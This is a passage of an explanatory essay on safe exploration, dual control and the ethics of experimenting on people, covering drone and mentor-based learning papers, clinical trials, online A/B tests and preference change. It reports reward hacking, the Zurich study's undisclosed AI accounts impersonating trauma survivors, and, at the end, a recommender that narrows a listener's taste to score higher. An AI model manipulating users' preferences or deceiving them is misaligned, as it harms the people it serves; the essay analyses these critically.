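Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, combine a hard constraint with a spending limit. They object that the results of the usual information bonus depend heavily on its weight. Their test case is a simulated drone that has to reach a goal without knowing how much air resistance, or drag, it will meet. The method repeats six steps:

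1. Compute a backup plan that reaches the goal safely for every drag value that is still possible.
2. Propose detours of different lengths that would reveal more about the drag and then rejoin the backup plan.
3. Reject any detour that could become unsafe for some possible drag value or disturbance.
4. Reject any detour that would take the cost over the budget.
5. Fly the remaining detour that promises the largest reduction in uncertainty, with a discount for longer detours. If none remains, follow the backup plan.
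6. Use the new measurements to narrow the range of possible drag values, then compute a new backup plan.

For the safety check, the computer surrounds each plan with a "tube" that contains every state the drone could reach under the remaining uncertainty. The whole tube has to stay within the safe limits. For the budget check, suppose the limit is 110, the drone has already used 30, and the backup plan would use another 68. A detour that adds 9 would pass with a total of 107, while one that adds 13 would fail with a total of 111.

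In two simulated flights, the drone's total cost was 82.5% and 81.3% of what it would have been without learning. The detours increased the total cost, but knowing the drag let the drone plan less cautiously, which reduced it by more. The second flight had two unknown drag coefficients and went through a narrow corridor, where the safety check rejected many detours. The drone narrowed the range of one coefficient by 89% and the other by only 34%.

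Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, extended the method and compared it with two rivals. One learned only from ordinary flight, and the other added a weighted information bonus. The table gives the cost of each flight as a percentage of the cost without learning:

| Scenario | Ordinary flight only | Weighted bonus | Gatekeeper | Share of exploration budget used |
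|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.9 | 91.3 | 64.1 | 0% |
| 2 | 78.2 | 81.5 | 77.7 | 6% |
| 3 | 78.2 | 80.8 | 77.2 | Under 1% |

The weighted bonus reduced uncertainty slightly more than the gatekeeper in every scenario, but its flight performance was always the worst of the three. The gatekeeper's advantage over ordinary flight was small in the second and third scenarios because a drone learns a lot about drag just by flying. The gatekeeper used little of its budget, so these tests don't show how it behaves when learning requires more of that budget.

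The 2026 version also covers systems without a guaranteed backup plan, such as a racing car on a track with unknown grip. It simulates each plan with many random values for the unknowns and accepts only plans that meet a probability limit. In both versions, the budget applies to predicted costs, so the real cost of a detour can be higher.

A taxi could follow the same steps with a passenger. The backup plan would be the usual gentle route, the detour a slightly brisker one, and the budget an allowance of discomfort for the month. But the drone's guarantee holds only if the true drag lies in the initial range, disturbances stay within a known bound, the drone measures its own state perfectly, and a safe backup plan exists from the start. A taxi can't measure its passenger's comfort perfectly, and it may not have a route that suits every passenger.

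### Allowing a temporary setback

A rule that every action must make progress would forbid many useful tests. *Belief-Informed Hybrid Control with Almost-Sure Target-Set Convergence* (Enwerem, Kemal and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this rule by giving the controller a fixed amount of slack for its whole run. In the paper's main example, each action should cut the expected squared distance to the target by at least 10%. If an action falls short, the controller deducts the shortfall from its slack, and it can't take an action that needs more than remains. Separate conditions exclude unsafe actions.

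The controller starts at a squared distance of 1 with slack of 0.12, and doesn't know whether its pushes move the system towards the target or away from it. It considers three kinds of action:

| First action | Expected squared distance afterwards | Slack needed |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.000 | 0.100 |
| Small test push | 1.005 | 0.105 |
| Strong push | 1.543 | 0.643 |

A controller that looks one step ahead does nothing, because that gives the lowest expected distance. It then has only 0.02 of slack left, too little for any action, so it is stuck. A controller that looks two steps ahead chooses the test push. The result reveals which direction is right, and every strong push after that cuts the squared distance by 63%. This controller comes within 0.01 of the target by the eleventh decision.

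The slack limits only the expected setback, so an actual setback can exceed the limit. If the test push goes the wrong way, the squared distance rises to 1.105, a shortfall of 0.205. The controller can also run out of permitted actions. In a simulated assembly task with slippery parts, it correctly detected that every available action needed more slack than it had left. A real system would need a fallback for this case.

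### Many small probes or a few large ones

One test push was enough in that example because the measurements had no noise. People's reactions are noisy, so a machine usually has to probe more than once and has to choose how large each probe should be. Suppose the walking assistant knows that a person either welcomes encouragement (θ = 1) or resents it just as strongly (θ = −1), and thinks both equally likely. As before, the response to a push u is y = θu + e, where the noise e has a variance of 1. The best way to combine several evenings is to multiply each response by that evening's push and add up the results:

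S = Σuy = θ × Σu² + Σue

The assistant then guesses θ = 1 if S is positive and θ = −1 if it is negative. Write I for Σu², the sum of the squared pushes. If θ is 1, S has a normal distribution with mean I and variance I, so

P(wrong guess) = Φ(−√I)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For an error rate of 2.5%, √I has to be 1.96, so the squared pushes have to add up to about 3.84. Four pushes of size 1 are slightly more than enough, and so are 96 pushes of size 0.2 exactly enough.

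In general the assistant needs 3.84 ÷ u² pushes of size u. If one push does harm h(u), then

total harm = 3.84 × h(u) ÷ u²

The best size is therefore the one with the least harm per unit of squared push, which depends on how harm grows:

| Harm from one push of size u | Total for four pushes of 1 | Total for 96 pushes of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| u² | 4 | 3.84 |
| u | 4 | 19.2 |
| None up to 0.5, then u − 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
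| u² + 0.1, because every push also interrupts | 4.4 | 13.4 |

If harm grows with the square of the push, splitting the test into smaller pushes doesn't change the total harm (the first row differs only because four pushes collect a little more evidence than necessary). If harm grows in proportion to the push, a few large pushes do less harm in total, though a hard limit on the size of a push may rule them out. If pushes below some threshold are harmless, small ones are clearly better.

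Another advantage of small pushes is that the assistant can check its evidence each evening and stop as soon as it is 97.5% sure. On average it would then need fewer than half of the 96. But the calculation assumes that the person's attitude stays the same for up to three months and that even a tiny push has a proportionate effect. People may not notice a very gentle push, which would make it harmless but could also make it useless as a test.

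### Learning without taking the risk

A machine can often learn about a risky option without carrying it out. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy and colleagues, 2019) presents ReQueST, a method that generates imaginary behaviour and asks the user to rate it. A hypothetical car can leave the road without hurting anybody, and the user's low rating teaches the reward model that leaving the road is bad. The paper tests ReQueST on recognising digits, steering a point through a two-dimensional space and driving a simulated racing car. ReQueST needed fewer ratings than the methods it was compared with, and it exposed reward hacking, where a system exploits mistakes in its learned reward, before deployment.

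The ratings are safe to collect, but the machine also needs a model of the world to generate realistic behaviour. *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (2022), which uses ReQueST for comparison, notes that the original method learned its world model from random sampling in the environment. A household robot couldn't safely collect data that way in a kitchen. ReQueST must also balance realistic behaviour against informative behaviour, and the best balance varied between tasks. It also depends on users being able to judge what they are shown, but someone watching a video of a brisk drive may not be able to tell that it would make them sick.

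Another approach is to let the machine try only actions it can undo. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) lists methods that restrict a learner to actions from which it can probably return to its current state. The learner first has to identify those actions. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) proposed inferring reversibility from the order of events. If recordings show whole vases breaking but never broken vases becoming whole, breaking a vase is probably irreversible.

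When a trial affects people, reversing the change may not be enough. A thermostat that lowers the heating overnight as a test can warm the room again, but it can't restore the sleep somebody lost.

### Asking before an irreversible step

Suppose a machine faces two untried buttons. One leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them in advance. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. No learning rule can solve it by trial and error, because the first mistake is permanent. Their solution is to let the machine ask a mentor, who then shows it what action he or she would take.

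Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that a mentor alone isn't enough to prevent catastrophe. If the number of questions the machine asks grows more slowly than the number of decisions it makes, then in the worst case it becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as decisions accumulate. This holds even if the mentor would certainly have avoided one.

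The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so the machine learns nothing about one section by asking about another. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common sections and a million decisions, and the machine asks 1,000 questions. It must guess in at least 90% of sections, and about half of its guesses are wrong. With typical values in the proof's construction, a wrong action has on average a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The machine takes about 450,000 wrong actions, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

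The same paper gives conditions under which asking does work. The most important is "local generalization", which requires that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. For two situations x and x′, the chance of avoiding catastrophe in x may differ by at most

L × the distance between x and x′

depending on whether the machine takes the mentor's action for x or for x′. Here L is a fixed number. The mentor's policy also has to belong to a known family of rules that a machine could learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, which excludes the 10,000 unrelated sections.

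The algorithm predicts what the mentor would do, then checks whether the mentor has chosen that action in a sufficiently similar situation before. If so, it takes the action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor what to do. As the number of decisions grows, the algorithm's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, while the share of decisions on which it asks falls towards zero. The 2025 paper extends this to tasks where the algorithm must also earn reward, and proves that its average reward approaches the mentor's.

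The number of questions can still be enormous. The 2025 bound grows with the number of decisions T as

T^((2n + 1) ÷ (2n + 2))

where n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. For a million decisions, leaving out constants, this comes to about 32,000 questions if n is 1 and about 530,000 if n is 10. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody has.

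The guarantee also depends on how safe the mentor is. Plaut and colleagues suggest in the earlier paper that if a high-stakes application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid that application.

### Why a machine can't explore everything safely

Cohen and colleagues study machines that explore on their own and are "asymptotically optimal", meaning that they are guaranteed to eventually act as well as possible from wherever they are, in any environment that a computer could simulate. This standard is lenient, because an agent that falls into an inescapable trap still meets it if it eventually acts as well as the trap allows. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes one such agent, Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more.

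Their theorem assumes that the environment offers no way to get nearly perfect rewards forever. Under that assumption, every conceivable event either happens to such an agent or eventually becomes impossible for it to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or becomes so restricted that it can't destroy itself, a state they call "incapacitated".

The proof relies on the fact that the agent can never rule out that an action will work next time. Suppose it has tried some action 50 times with bad results. Those results are also consistent with a world in which the 51st attempt leads to perfect rewards forever. To be optimal in that world as well, the agent has to try again, and the same argument applies after every failure, so it tries every action infinitely often. If an action has even a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's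 chance of surviving 500 attempts is 0.7%, and its chance of surviving forever is zero.

The theorem applies to agents that have to succeed in every computable world, so it doesn't rule out safe learning by a taxi that only needs to tell two types of passenger apart. An agent that weighs the value of information can decide that another attempt isn't worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, and one of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but never testing it. Incomplete learning badly hurt the seller in the pricing example, but it can keep an agent safe.

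The paper also proposes an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and defers more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and defers less and less. The paper favours this over letting a mentor veto dangerous actions, because people may avoid a complicated, dangerous sequence of actions only because it would never occur to them, and might not recognise the danger if a machine proposed it.

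### When the harm itself is unknown

Every hard constraint, including Hu and colleagues' failure set and Naveed and colleagues' safe limits, needs a definition of harm before learning starts. This is easy for a collision, but a brisk corner may be fun for one passenger, unpleasant for another and painful for somebody recovering from back surgery. The taxi is probing to find out which passenger it has, so it would have to define harm before learning the preferences that partly determine it.

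A cautious system runs only trials that would be harmless to every type of person who might be there. Suppose a thermostat has a new resident who might be comfortable between 16 and 22 degrees or between 20 and 26. It can safely try anything from 20 to 22. If the resident might also be comfortable only between 23 and 27, no temperature suits all three types, and the thermostat has no safe first trial. Leaving the heating off wouldn't help, because whatever temperature the room settled at would be uncomfortable for at least one type. Allowing for fewer types of people leaves more trials to learn from, but the safety guarantee then doesn't cover anyone the designer left out.

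This is less of an obstacle for grave harms, because people disagree about them much less than about comfort. Almost everyone wants to avoid being burned, poisoned or run over, so a designer can forbid these outcomes in advance and let the machine learn how much people mind mild discomfort. The designer can still forget a danger, as the designer in the lava example did. And even when people agree that an outcome is terrible, the machine may not know which actions lead to it. Nobody wants a severe allergic reaction, but whether a peanut sauce causes one depends on who eats it. A cooking robot should find that out by asking, because testing the sauce on someone could kill them.

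The range of permitted trials can also grow as the machine learns. If the resident says that 22 degrees is never too cold, the thermostat can rule out the third type and start with trials between 20 and 22. If it later finds that the resident is the first type, it can try anything down to 16. The gatekeeper method similarly narrows the range of possible drag values and computes a less cautious backup plan. This approach works only if at least one trial or question is safe at the beginning and the true type is on the list.

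A system that can ask a mentor doesn't need a complete list of harms. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm is never given a definition of catastrophe and relies on the mentor's choices to avoid it. A person is the natural mentor when the danger depends on what they like or can tolerate, but not when it depends on facts they may not know. A resident can tell the cooking robot about a nut allergy but may not know that a new medicine makes grapefruit dangerous, so the robot would have to ask a pharmacist about that.

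## Experimenting on people: consent, risk and who benefits

A pharmacist's advice can stop a robot from poisoning somebody, and a hard constraint can stop a taxi from taking dangerous corners, but neither settles whether a machine may run milder experiments on people at all. The objective in dual control adds up costs over time regardless of who bears them. That may not matter much with a single long-term user, because the person who puts up with the test later gets the better service, but it matters a great deal when a company experiments on some users to improve its service for others.

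In the walking assistant example, the best first push was 1.27 when the later period counted ten times. Suppose those ten evenings belong to ten other people, who respond to encouragement exactly as the first person does. The push raises the first person's expected error to 2.75, compared with 2.00 if the assistant had left them alone. It lowers the expected error of each of the other ten from 1.80 to 1.52, so the total error falls by about 2.1. This is the best plan under the Bellman equation, whether or not the first person agreed to it.

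### What research ethics adds

The standard statement of research ethics in the United States is the Belmont Report of 1979, which the health department (HHS) publishes online as *Read the Belmont Report*. A national commission wrote it and based it on three principles.

The first principle is respect for persons, which in practice means informed consent. People must learn what the research involves, understand it, agree without undue pressure and be free to withdraw at any time. The second, beneficence, is the closest to a control objective, because it weighs expected benefits, including those to society, against possible harms. But the commission gave special weight to the risks to research subjects and ruled out brutal treatment whatever the benefit. The third, justice, concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits. The commission's example was the Tuskegee study, which left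 poor, rural Black men with syphilis untreated so that researchers could follow the course of a disease that was not confined to them.

The commission also distinguished research, which aims at general knowledge, from practice, which aims only to help a particular person. In dual control, every action can serve both purposes. A taxi that learns only how to drive its own passenger resembles a doctor adjusting a dose, which is practice. A company that pools the results to set the behaviour of every taxi is much closer to research, and the Belmont Report calls for a review of any activity that contains an element of research. However, the commission expressly declined to make policy on social experiments.

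Asking for consent can spoil a test, because a passenger who knows that the car is taking a corner fast as an experiment may react differently. The commission allowed researchers to withhold information only if the research requires it, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is a plan to tell people afterwards where appropriate. Researchers must still answer direct questions truthfully.

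Medicine also requires clinical equipoise before a patient's treatment can be chosen at random. Equipoise holds when expert clinicians honestly disagree about which treatment is better. An older version required the individual investigator to be uncertain, so a doctor with a hunch could not meet it. *Towards Regulatory-Confirmed Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2025) adds that the trial must be designed to resolve the disagreement. In dual control terms, equipoise is roughly the case where probing causes the patient no expected loss, because the profession as a whole can't say which treatment is better.

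### Learning while treating patients

Medical statisticians took up this problem well before Feldbaum did. In 1933 Thompson proposed giving each new patient a treatment with a probability equal to the current probability that it is the better one. Trials that shift patients towards the treatment that appears to be working better are called response-adaptive. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reviews the long argument about them.

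The most notorious example is a 1985 trial of ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, in newborn babies with respiratory failure. The researchers assigned each baby's treatment at random, as if drawing a ball from an urn. In the usual version of this method, the urn starts with one ball for each treatment. Each survival adds a ball for the treatment that baby received, and each death adds one for the other treatment. After one survival on ECMO and one death on conventional treatment, the urn holds three ECMO balls and one conventional ball, so the next baby has a 75% chance of ECMO.

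All 11 babies who received ECMO survived, and the one who received conventional treatment died. The design worked about as well as anyone could hope for those 12 babies, but it produced weak evidence, because we can infer very little from one death about how many babies conventional treatment would have saved. If the treatments were equally good and exactly one of the 12 babies was going to die, the chance that it would be the one on conventional treatment was 1 in 12 (treating the assignments as fixed).

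The imbalance helped prompt a second trial, which Ware reported in 1989. The researchers assigned babies to the two treatments in roughly equal numbers until one group had four deaths, then gave ECMO to all later babies. In the first stage, all nine babies on ECMO survived, while four of the ten on conventional treatment died. If the first trial had been more convincing, some of the four who died might have received ECMO.

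The second trial's limit of four deaths is a stopping rule, which ends a comparison early once the results are clear enough. Stopping rules need stronger evidence at each look than a single test at the end would. If researchers look at the data five times, at equal intervals, and stop as soon as a difference passes the usual 5% threshold, they have about a 14% chance of declaring a difference that doesn't exist. Lowering the threshold to about 1.6% at each look brings the overall chance back to 5%.

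### Whether shifting patients is fairer

Much of the dispute is about how far to shift patients. One kind of adaptive trial minimises the expected number of treatment failures while keeping the comparison as precise as the researchers need:

minimise (1 − p₀)N₀ + (1 − p₁)N₁, subject to p₀(1 − p₀) ÷ N₀ + p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ N₁ = C

Here p₀ and p₁ are the success rates of the old and new treatments, N₀ and N₁ are the numbers of patients who receive them, and C sets the precision. In the solution, N₁ ÷ N₀ equals √(p₁ ÷ p₀).

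Suppose the old treatment works for 20% of patients and the new one for 80%. A trial with 40 patients on each would have 40 failures on average. Under the formula, twice as many patients get the new treatment as the old. An equally precise trial then needs 60 patients on the new treatment and 30 on the old, and it would have 36 failures on average, even though it treats ten more people. Shifting some patients to the better treatment is therefore worthwhile, but the reduction in failures is modest even when the treatments differ this much. Researchers also don't know the success rates in advance and have to estimate them during the trial.

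More aggressive methods can end up giving more patients the worse treatment. Thall and colleagues simulated trials of up to 200 patients using Thompson's rule and found up to a 43% chance that the worse treatment would go to over 20 more patients than the better one. Robertson and colleagues note that this result applies to one method in particular scenarios and that other adaptive methods may behave differently.

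A trial can also mislead if the kind of patients joining it changes while it is running. If later patients are healthier and most of them receive the treatment that looked better early on, that treatment will seem more effective than it is. In one set of simulations with 100 patients, the success rate on the standard treatment rose by up to 24 percentage points during the trial. The chance of finding a difference where none existed stayed close to 5% under the method that minimises failures at a fixed precision, but rose from 5% to almost 25% under a method that puts the trial's own patients first.

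How much a trial should sacrifice for information also depends on how many people will use the answer, a number statisticians call the patient horizon. Suppose two treatments work for 50% and 60% of patients, but nobody knows which is which. Researchers split a trial's patients evenly between the two, then give everybody else the treatment that did better. If 200 people will ever need treatment, a trial of about 60, or 30% of them, produces the most successes overall. If 20,000 will need it, the best size is about 670, or just over 3%. With a rare disease, the people in the trial are a large share of everyone it could help, and the conflict between treating them and learning from them is much greater.

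Some critics argue that a trial breaks equipoise as soon as it favours one treatment. Robertson and colleagues reply that clinical equipoise never required an even split of opinion, and that the trial's current odds don't represent what the whole profession believes. This reply is easier to accept early in a trial than late, when the odds might be 13 to 1.

Shifting patients also creates an inequality because, as *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) points out, people who join later have a better chance of receiving the better treatment. Under the urn rule, the first baby has a 50% chance of ECMO, while a baby who arrived after the trial's 12 results would have a 93% chance. A patient who understood this and could safely wait would prefer to join late. Informed consent includes explaining this inequality, but telling patients the current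 odds would reveal interim results that the trial needs to keep confidential.

### Tests that users never agreed to

Online companies run far more experiments than hospitals do, mostly without asking for consent. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that social media users rarely know when they are in an "A/B test", which randomly shows people one of two versions. The risk is usually minimal, because most of these tests compare messages or formats.

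For a week in January 2012, Facebook ran an emotional-contagion experiment on 689,003 users, hiding some positive posts from some users' news feeds and some negative posts from others'. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported in 2014 that users who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words themselves, by about one word in a thousand. The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of a way to opt out.

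In an experiment that ran from late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI content. Some accounts pretended to be people with relevant experiences, including a trauma counsellor and a survivor of sexual assault. Some comments drew on personal traits that an AI had inferred from a user's earlier posts. The researchers told the moderators only afterwards. When the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, the university issued a formal warning, and the researchers decided not to publish.

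Under the commission's conditions, the Zurich team could argue that disclosure would have ruined the test, but they would have a much harder time arguing that impersonating a survivor of sexual assault posed only minimal risk to people who might be survivors themselves.

Ethics boards don't always ask about risks of this kind. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* describes an experiment with vaccination advertisements on Meta's platforms in six countries. The board approved it without requiring consent because the researchers saw only aggregate data. That protects users' privacy, but it doesn't reduce any harm the advertisements might do to them.

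The same questions now apply to chatbots. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI piloted advertising on free-tier ChatGPT users in the United States in early 2026. The Belmont commission warned against choosing subjects merely because they are easy to reach, although there is another reason to test advertising on free users, since it may pay for their service. Users also can't refuse a test, or complain about it, if they don't notice it. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) reports on a study of undisclosed advertisements in chatbot replies, in which many participants said that the AI had influenced their decisions.

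Researchers can study chatbots' effects on people who have agreed to take part. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 active ChatGPT users and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for one day or 14 days. The longer break slightly reduced loneliness, and the reduction was still there two weeks after people went back to AI. Most participants used AI mainly for productivity, so a company that measured only whether its chatbot's answers were useful would have missed this effect.

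### Accepting either policy but not the comparison

People's objections to experiments are too inconsistent to be explained by a desire for consent alone. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. The director either prints it on every doctor's badge, hangs it on the wall of every treatment room, or randomly assigns patients to one or the other to see which works better. On a scale of appropriateness from 1 to 5, participants rated the badge 3.93, the poster 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

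The effect remained when the choice was between "drug A" and "drug B", which gave participants no reason to prefer either. In the four experiments where the researchers coded people's comments, 18% of those who read about a comparison complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1% said this about a policy imposed on everybody, although nobody had asked for consent there either.

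Other researchers dispute how general this is. *Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) argues that people dislike an experiment no more than they dislike its worst option, and that a corrected analysis removes the effect in the seven scenarios tested. This matters because someone who objects to the poster has good reason to object to a trial that uses it. *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020) defends the original claim. Mazar and colleagues later reproduced the effect with the original materials, but not consistently in six altered versions. *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli, 2023) objects that those versions changed too many things at once to show why the results were inconsistent.

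Disapproval also doesn't stop people from choosing an experiment. In *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025) asked Germans about two ways of encouraging poor households to replace old refrigerators. Only 39% of one group picked a randomised comparison as the most moral option, but 61% of another group said they would choose it if they could decide. When a choice could determine what happened to 200 real households, 72% chose the comparison, as did 67% of policy experts. Participants could later earn money by predicting the results, which gave them a small stake in the information.

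The best argument for experiments is that the alternative is often an untested policy. Meyer and colleagues describe a test by the education company Pearson, which randomly gave schools software with or without encouraging messages. The public objected to the test, but students who saw no encouragement attempted more problems, so adding the messages for everybody without testing them could have done harm. *Terracotta* similarly argues that teachers run an experiment without a comparison group whenever they try something new on a whole class. OpenAI's release of the flattering GPT-4o update to all its users was also an experiment of this kind.

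This argument applies only where both options would be acceptable on their own. It doesn't excuse the Zurich study, because hardly anyone in the forum would have agreed to let undisclosed AI accounts invent traumas. The argument also justifies a comparison only if someone uses the result to choose the better option.

### Experimenting on an economy

A central bank that experiments with policy experiments on an entire population, and nobody can opt out. In *Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation* (2005), Cogley, Colacito and Sargent calculated how much the United States could have gained from such experiments in the early 1960s. Their simulated policymaker is unsure which of two models is true. In one, named after Samuelson and Solow, higher inflation lowers unemployment. In the other, named after Lucas, only unexpected inflation does, so planning for higher inflation doesn't reduce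 unemployment. The two models fitted the data from 1948 to 1963 almost equally well but imply very different policies.

The researchers solved two Bellman equations, one for a policymaker who plans for what they will learn from each policy and another for one who learns only passively. The difference between the two values is the benefit of deliberate experimentation. It was too small to see when both values were plotted on the same graph.

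Experimenting sped up learning, cutting the median time to find the right model by about 10%, or two years. But ordinary policy already moved inflation up and down with unemployment, and random shocks added further variation, so a policymaker who never experimented on purpose still learned almost as fast, an example of Tse's accidental learning. The benefit of experimenting was larger when the policymaker gave inflation more weight, because ordinary policy then varied less and provided less information. When the weight on inflation was very heavy, the benefit shrank again, because the policymaker kept planned inflation extremely low whether or not they experimented.

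Some economists reject such experiments. Blinder wrote that nobody runs them on a real economy "solely to sharpen your econometric estimates", and Lucas wrote that grand social experiments "are best admired at a distance". Cogley and colleagues suggest that such critics may suspect the policymaker of considering too few models, and concede that giving the policymaker only two models with known parameters understates the difficulty. In *Robustness and US Monetary Policy Experimentation* (2008), they and Hansen compute policies for a policymaker who distrusts the models and its own prior.

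The policymaker's objective penalises squared deviations in national unemployment, along with planned inflation, so a rise in unemployment counts as equally bad whoever loses their job. The ethical question is easier here because the policymaker gives up little by not experimenting.

### Putting the principles into the equations

A designer can build some of these principles into a controller as a constraint for each person:

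minimise the sum of E[Lᵢ] over everybody, subject to E[Lᵢ] ≤ Bᵢ + rᵢ for each person i

Lᵢ is the person's loss, Bᵢ is the loss they would expect without the test, and rᵢ is the extra expected loss they have agreed to accept. Without consent, rᵢ is zero. A review board could also cap rᵢ, so that nobody could agree to a serious risk that brings them no benefit.

In the walking example, if the test may not raise the first person's expected error above 2.00, the push can be at most 0.8, instead of 1.27. Each of the ten later people then has an expected error of 1.64 instead of 1.52. The total expected error is 18.37, compared with 17.94 without the constraint and 20.00 if the assistant does nothing on the first evening. The constraint protects the first person and keeps almost four fifths of the reduction in total error.

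The result depends heavily on the baseline Bᵢ. Somebody who signed up for encouragement could fairly say that the alternative to a test is the best push for them, which has an expected error of 1.80. The assistant then can't probe unless the person agrees to a higher expected error. If they accept an extra 0.20, the assistant can use the push of 0.8 again.

A controller that keeps every test within the limit could still choose the same people each time, so justice requires further constraints. A designer can limit each person's total harm over many tests, or test only on people who will use the result. Spreading a test over more people in milder doses doesn't always reduce the total harm, as the earlier arithmetic of small and large pushes showed. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* lists another problem: researchers' responsibility when an experiment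 harms participants. The constraint on each test limits that harm in advance but doesn't provide for compensation.

A right to leave means that once a person says stop, the controller may use only its ordinary actions. For the choice to be free, the ordinary service has to remain available, since the Belmont Report counts a threat to withdraw health services that a person is entitled to as undue influence. This right is easy to write down, but departures can bias what the assistant learns. Suppose half of users welcome encouragement and half resent it, and 10% of those who welcome it and 80% of those who resent it leave before the assistant records a response. Of those who remain, 82% welcome encouragement. An assistant that learned only from them would push everybody else too hard, so it has to treat leaving as evidence too.

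A deeper problem is that the controller calculates each expected loss from its own belief about the person, which is what it is trying to improve. A push of 0.8 leaves the first person no worse off on average over everything the assistant thinks possible. But if that person resents encouragement, with a θ of −1, their expected error is 4.24, more than double what it would be without the push. The person may know this when the assistant doesn't. Asking for consent is therefore also a way to learn about them, since someone who hates being nagged can say so before the first push.

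People the machine can't ask don't have this protection. A driver in the next lane never agreed to let an automated car crowd them, and may never benefit from what it learns. Their rᵢ is zero, so the car may use only probes that it expects to leave them no worse off than its ordinary driving would.

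## When a question or trial changes what the person wants

A test can leave people no worse off by their own standards and still change those standards. Dual control normally assumes that θ is fixed, or drifts for reasons unrelated to the controller, so measuring θ doesn't change it. Pressing a brake pedal once leaves the brakes much as they were, but asking somebody to choose between two songs may change how much they like each one.

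### How asking and choosing shape the answer

People often form a preference when asked for it, rather than recalling one they already hold. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews the evidence, the best-known of which concerns framing. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the safer programme was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble, but only 22% did when it was described as letting 400 die. In 2014 Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with 36 groups of participants and found an effect about half as large (0.60 on a standard scale, against 1.13 originally).

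Question order also affects people's answers. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of Americans called Bill Clinton honest if the interviewer asked about him first, and 57% did if the interviewer had just asked about Al Gore. Gore's figure fell from 68% to 60% when he came second.

Choosing can also change later liking. After people pick one of two similar items, they tend to raise their rating of the chosen one and lower their rating of the rejected one. Chen and Risen showed in 2010 that much of this shift could appear even if preferences stayed the same. If someone's ratings are noisy, their choice is extra evidence of what they liked all along, so later ratings would move apart anyway. A 2021 meta-analysis by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman covered only studies that controlled for this, and still found an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations.

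According to Kanwal and Tran, choices change preferences most often when the initial preference is weak or uncertain. This complicates active learning because volume removal can favour choices between options the person barely distinguishes. Answering may then create the preference the machine was meant to measure.

Most of these effects concern single answers, but longer exposure to a system can have broader effects. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being.

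### A model in which θ moves

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this into the mathematics by making θ part of what the machine's action can change:

P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Here s is the state of the world, a is the machine's action, and s′ and θ′ are the state and the preference afterwards. The standard model is the special case where θ′ always equals θ.

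To update its belief, the machine has to predict how its action changes θ before it interprets the response. Suppose a recommender assigns a 30% probability to a listener preferring hits to varied playlists, and a week of hits would convert half of the listeners who don't. After that week, the probability should be 30% + (half of 70%) = 65%, even before the listener responds. A recommender that treats θ as fixed would count the converts as listeners who already preferred hits.

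Even a machine that knows θ perfectly can have a reason to change it. Suppose a listener is satisfied with each day's music to the following degree:

| | Varied playlists | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| Listener with varied taste | 6 | 3 |
| Listener with narrow taste | 4 | 8 |

The listener starts with varied taste, and one day of hits permanently narrows it. If the recommender plays varied music for H days, total satisfaction is 6H. If it plays only hits, the total is 3 + 8(H − 1), or 8H − 5, which is higher when H is at least 3. A recommender scored on satisfaction over a month would therefore play only hits, which lowers satisfaction on the first day but makes the listener easier to please afterwards.

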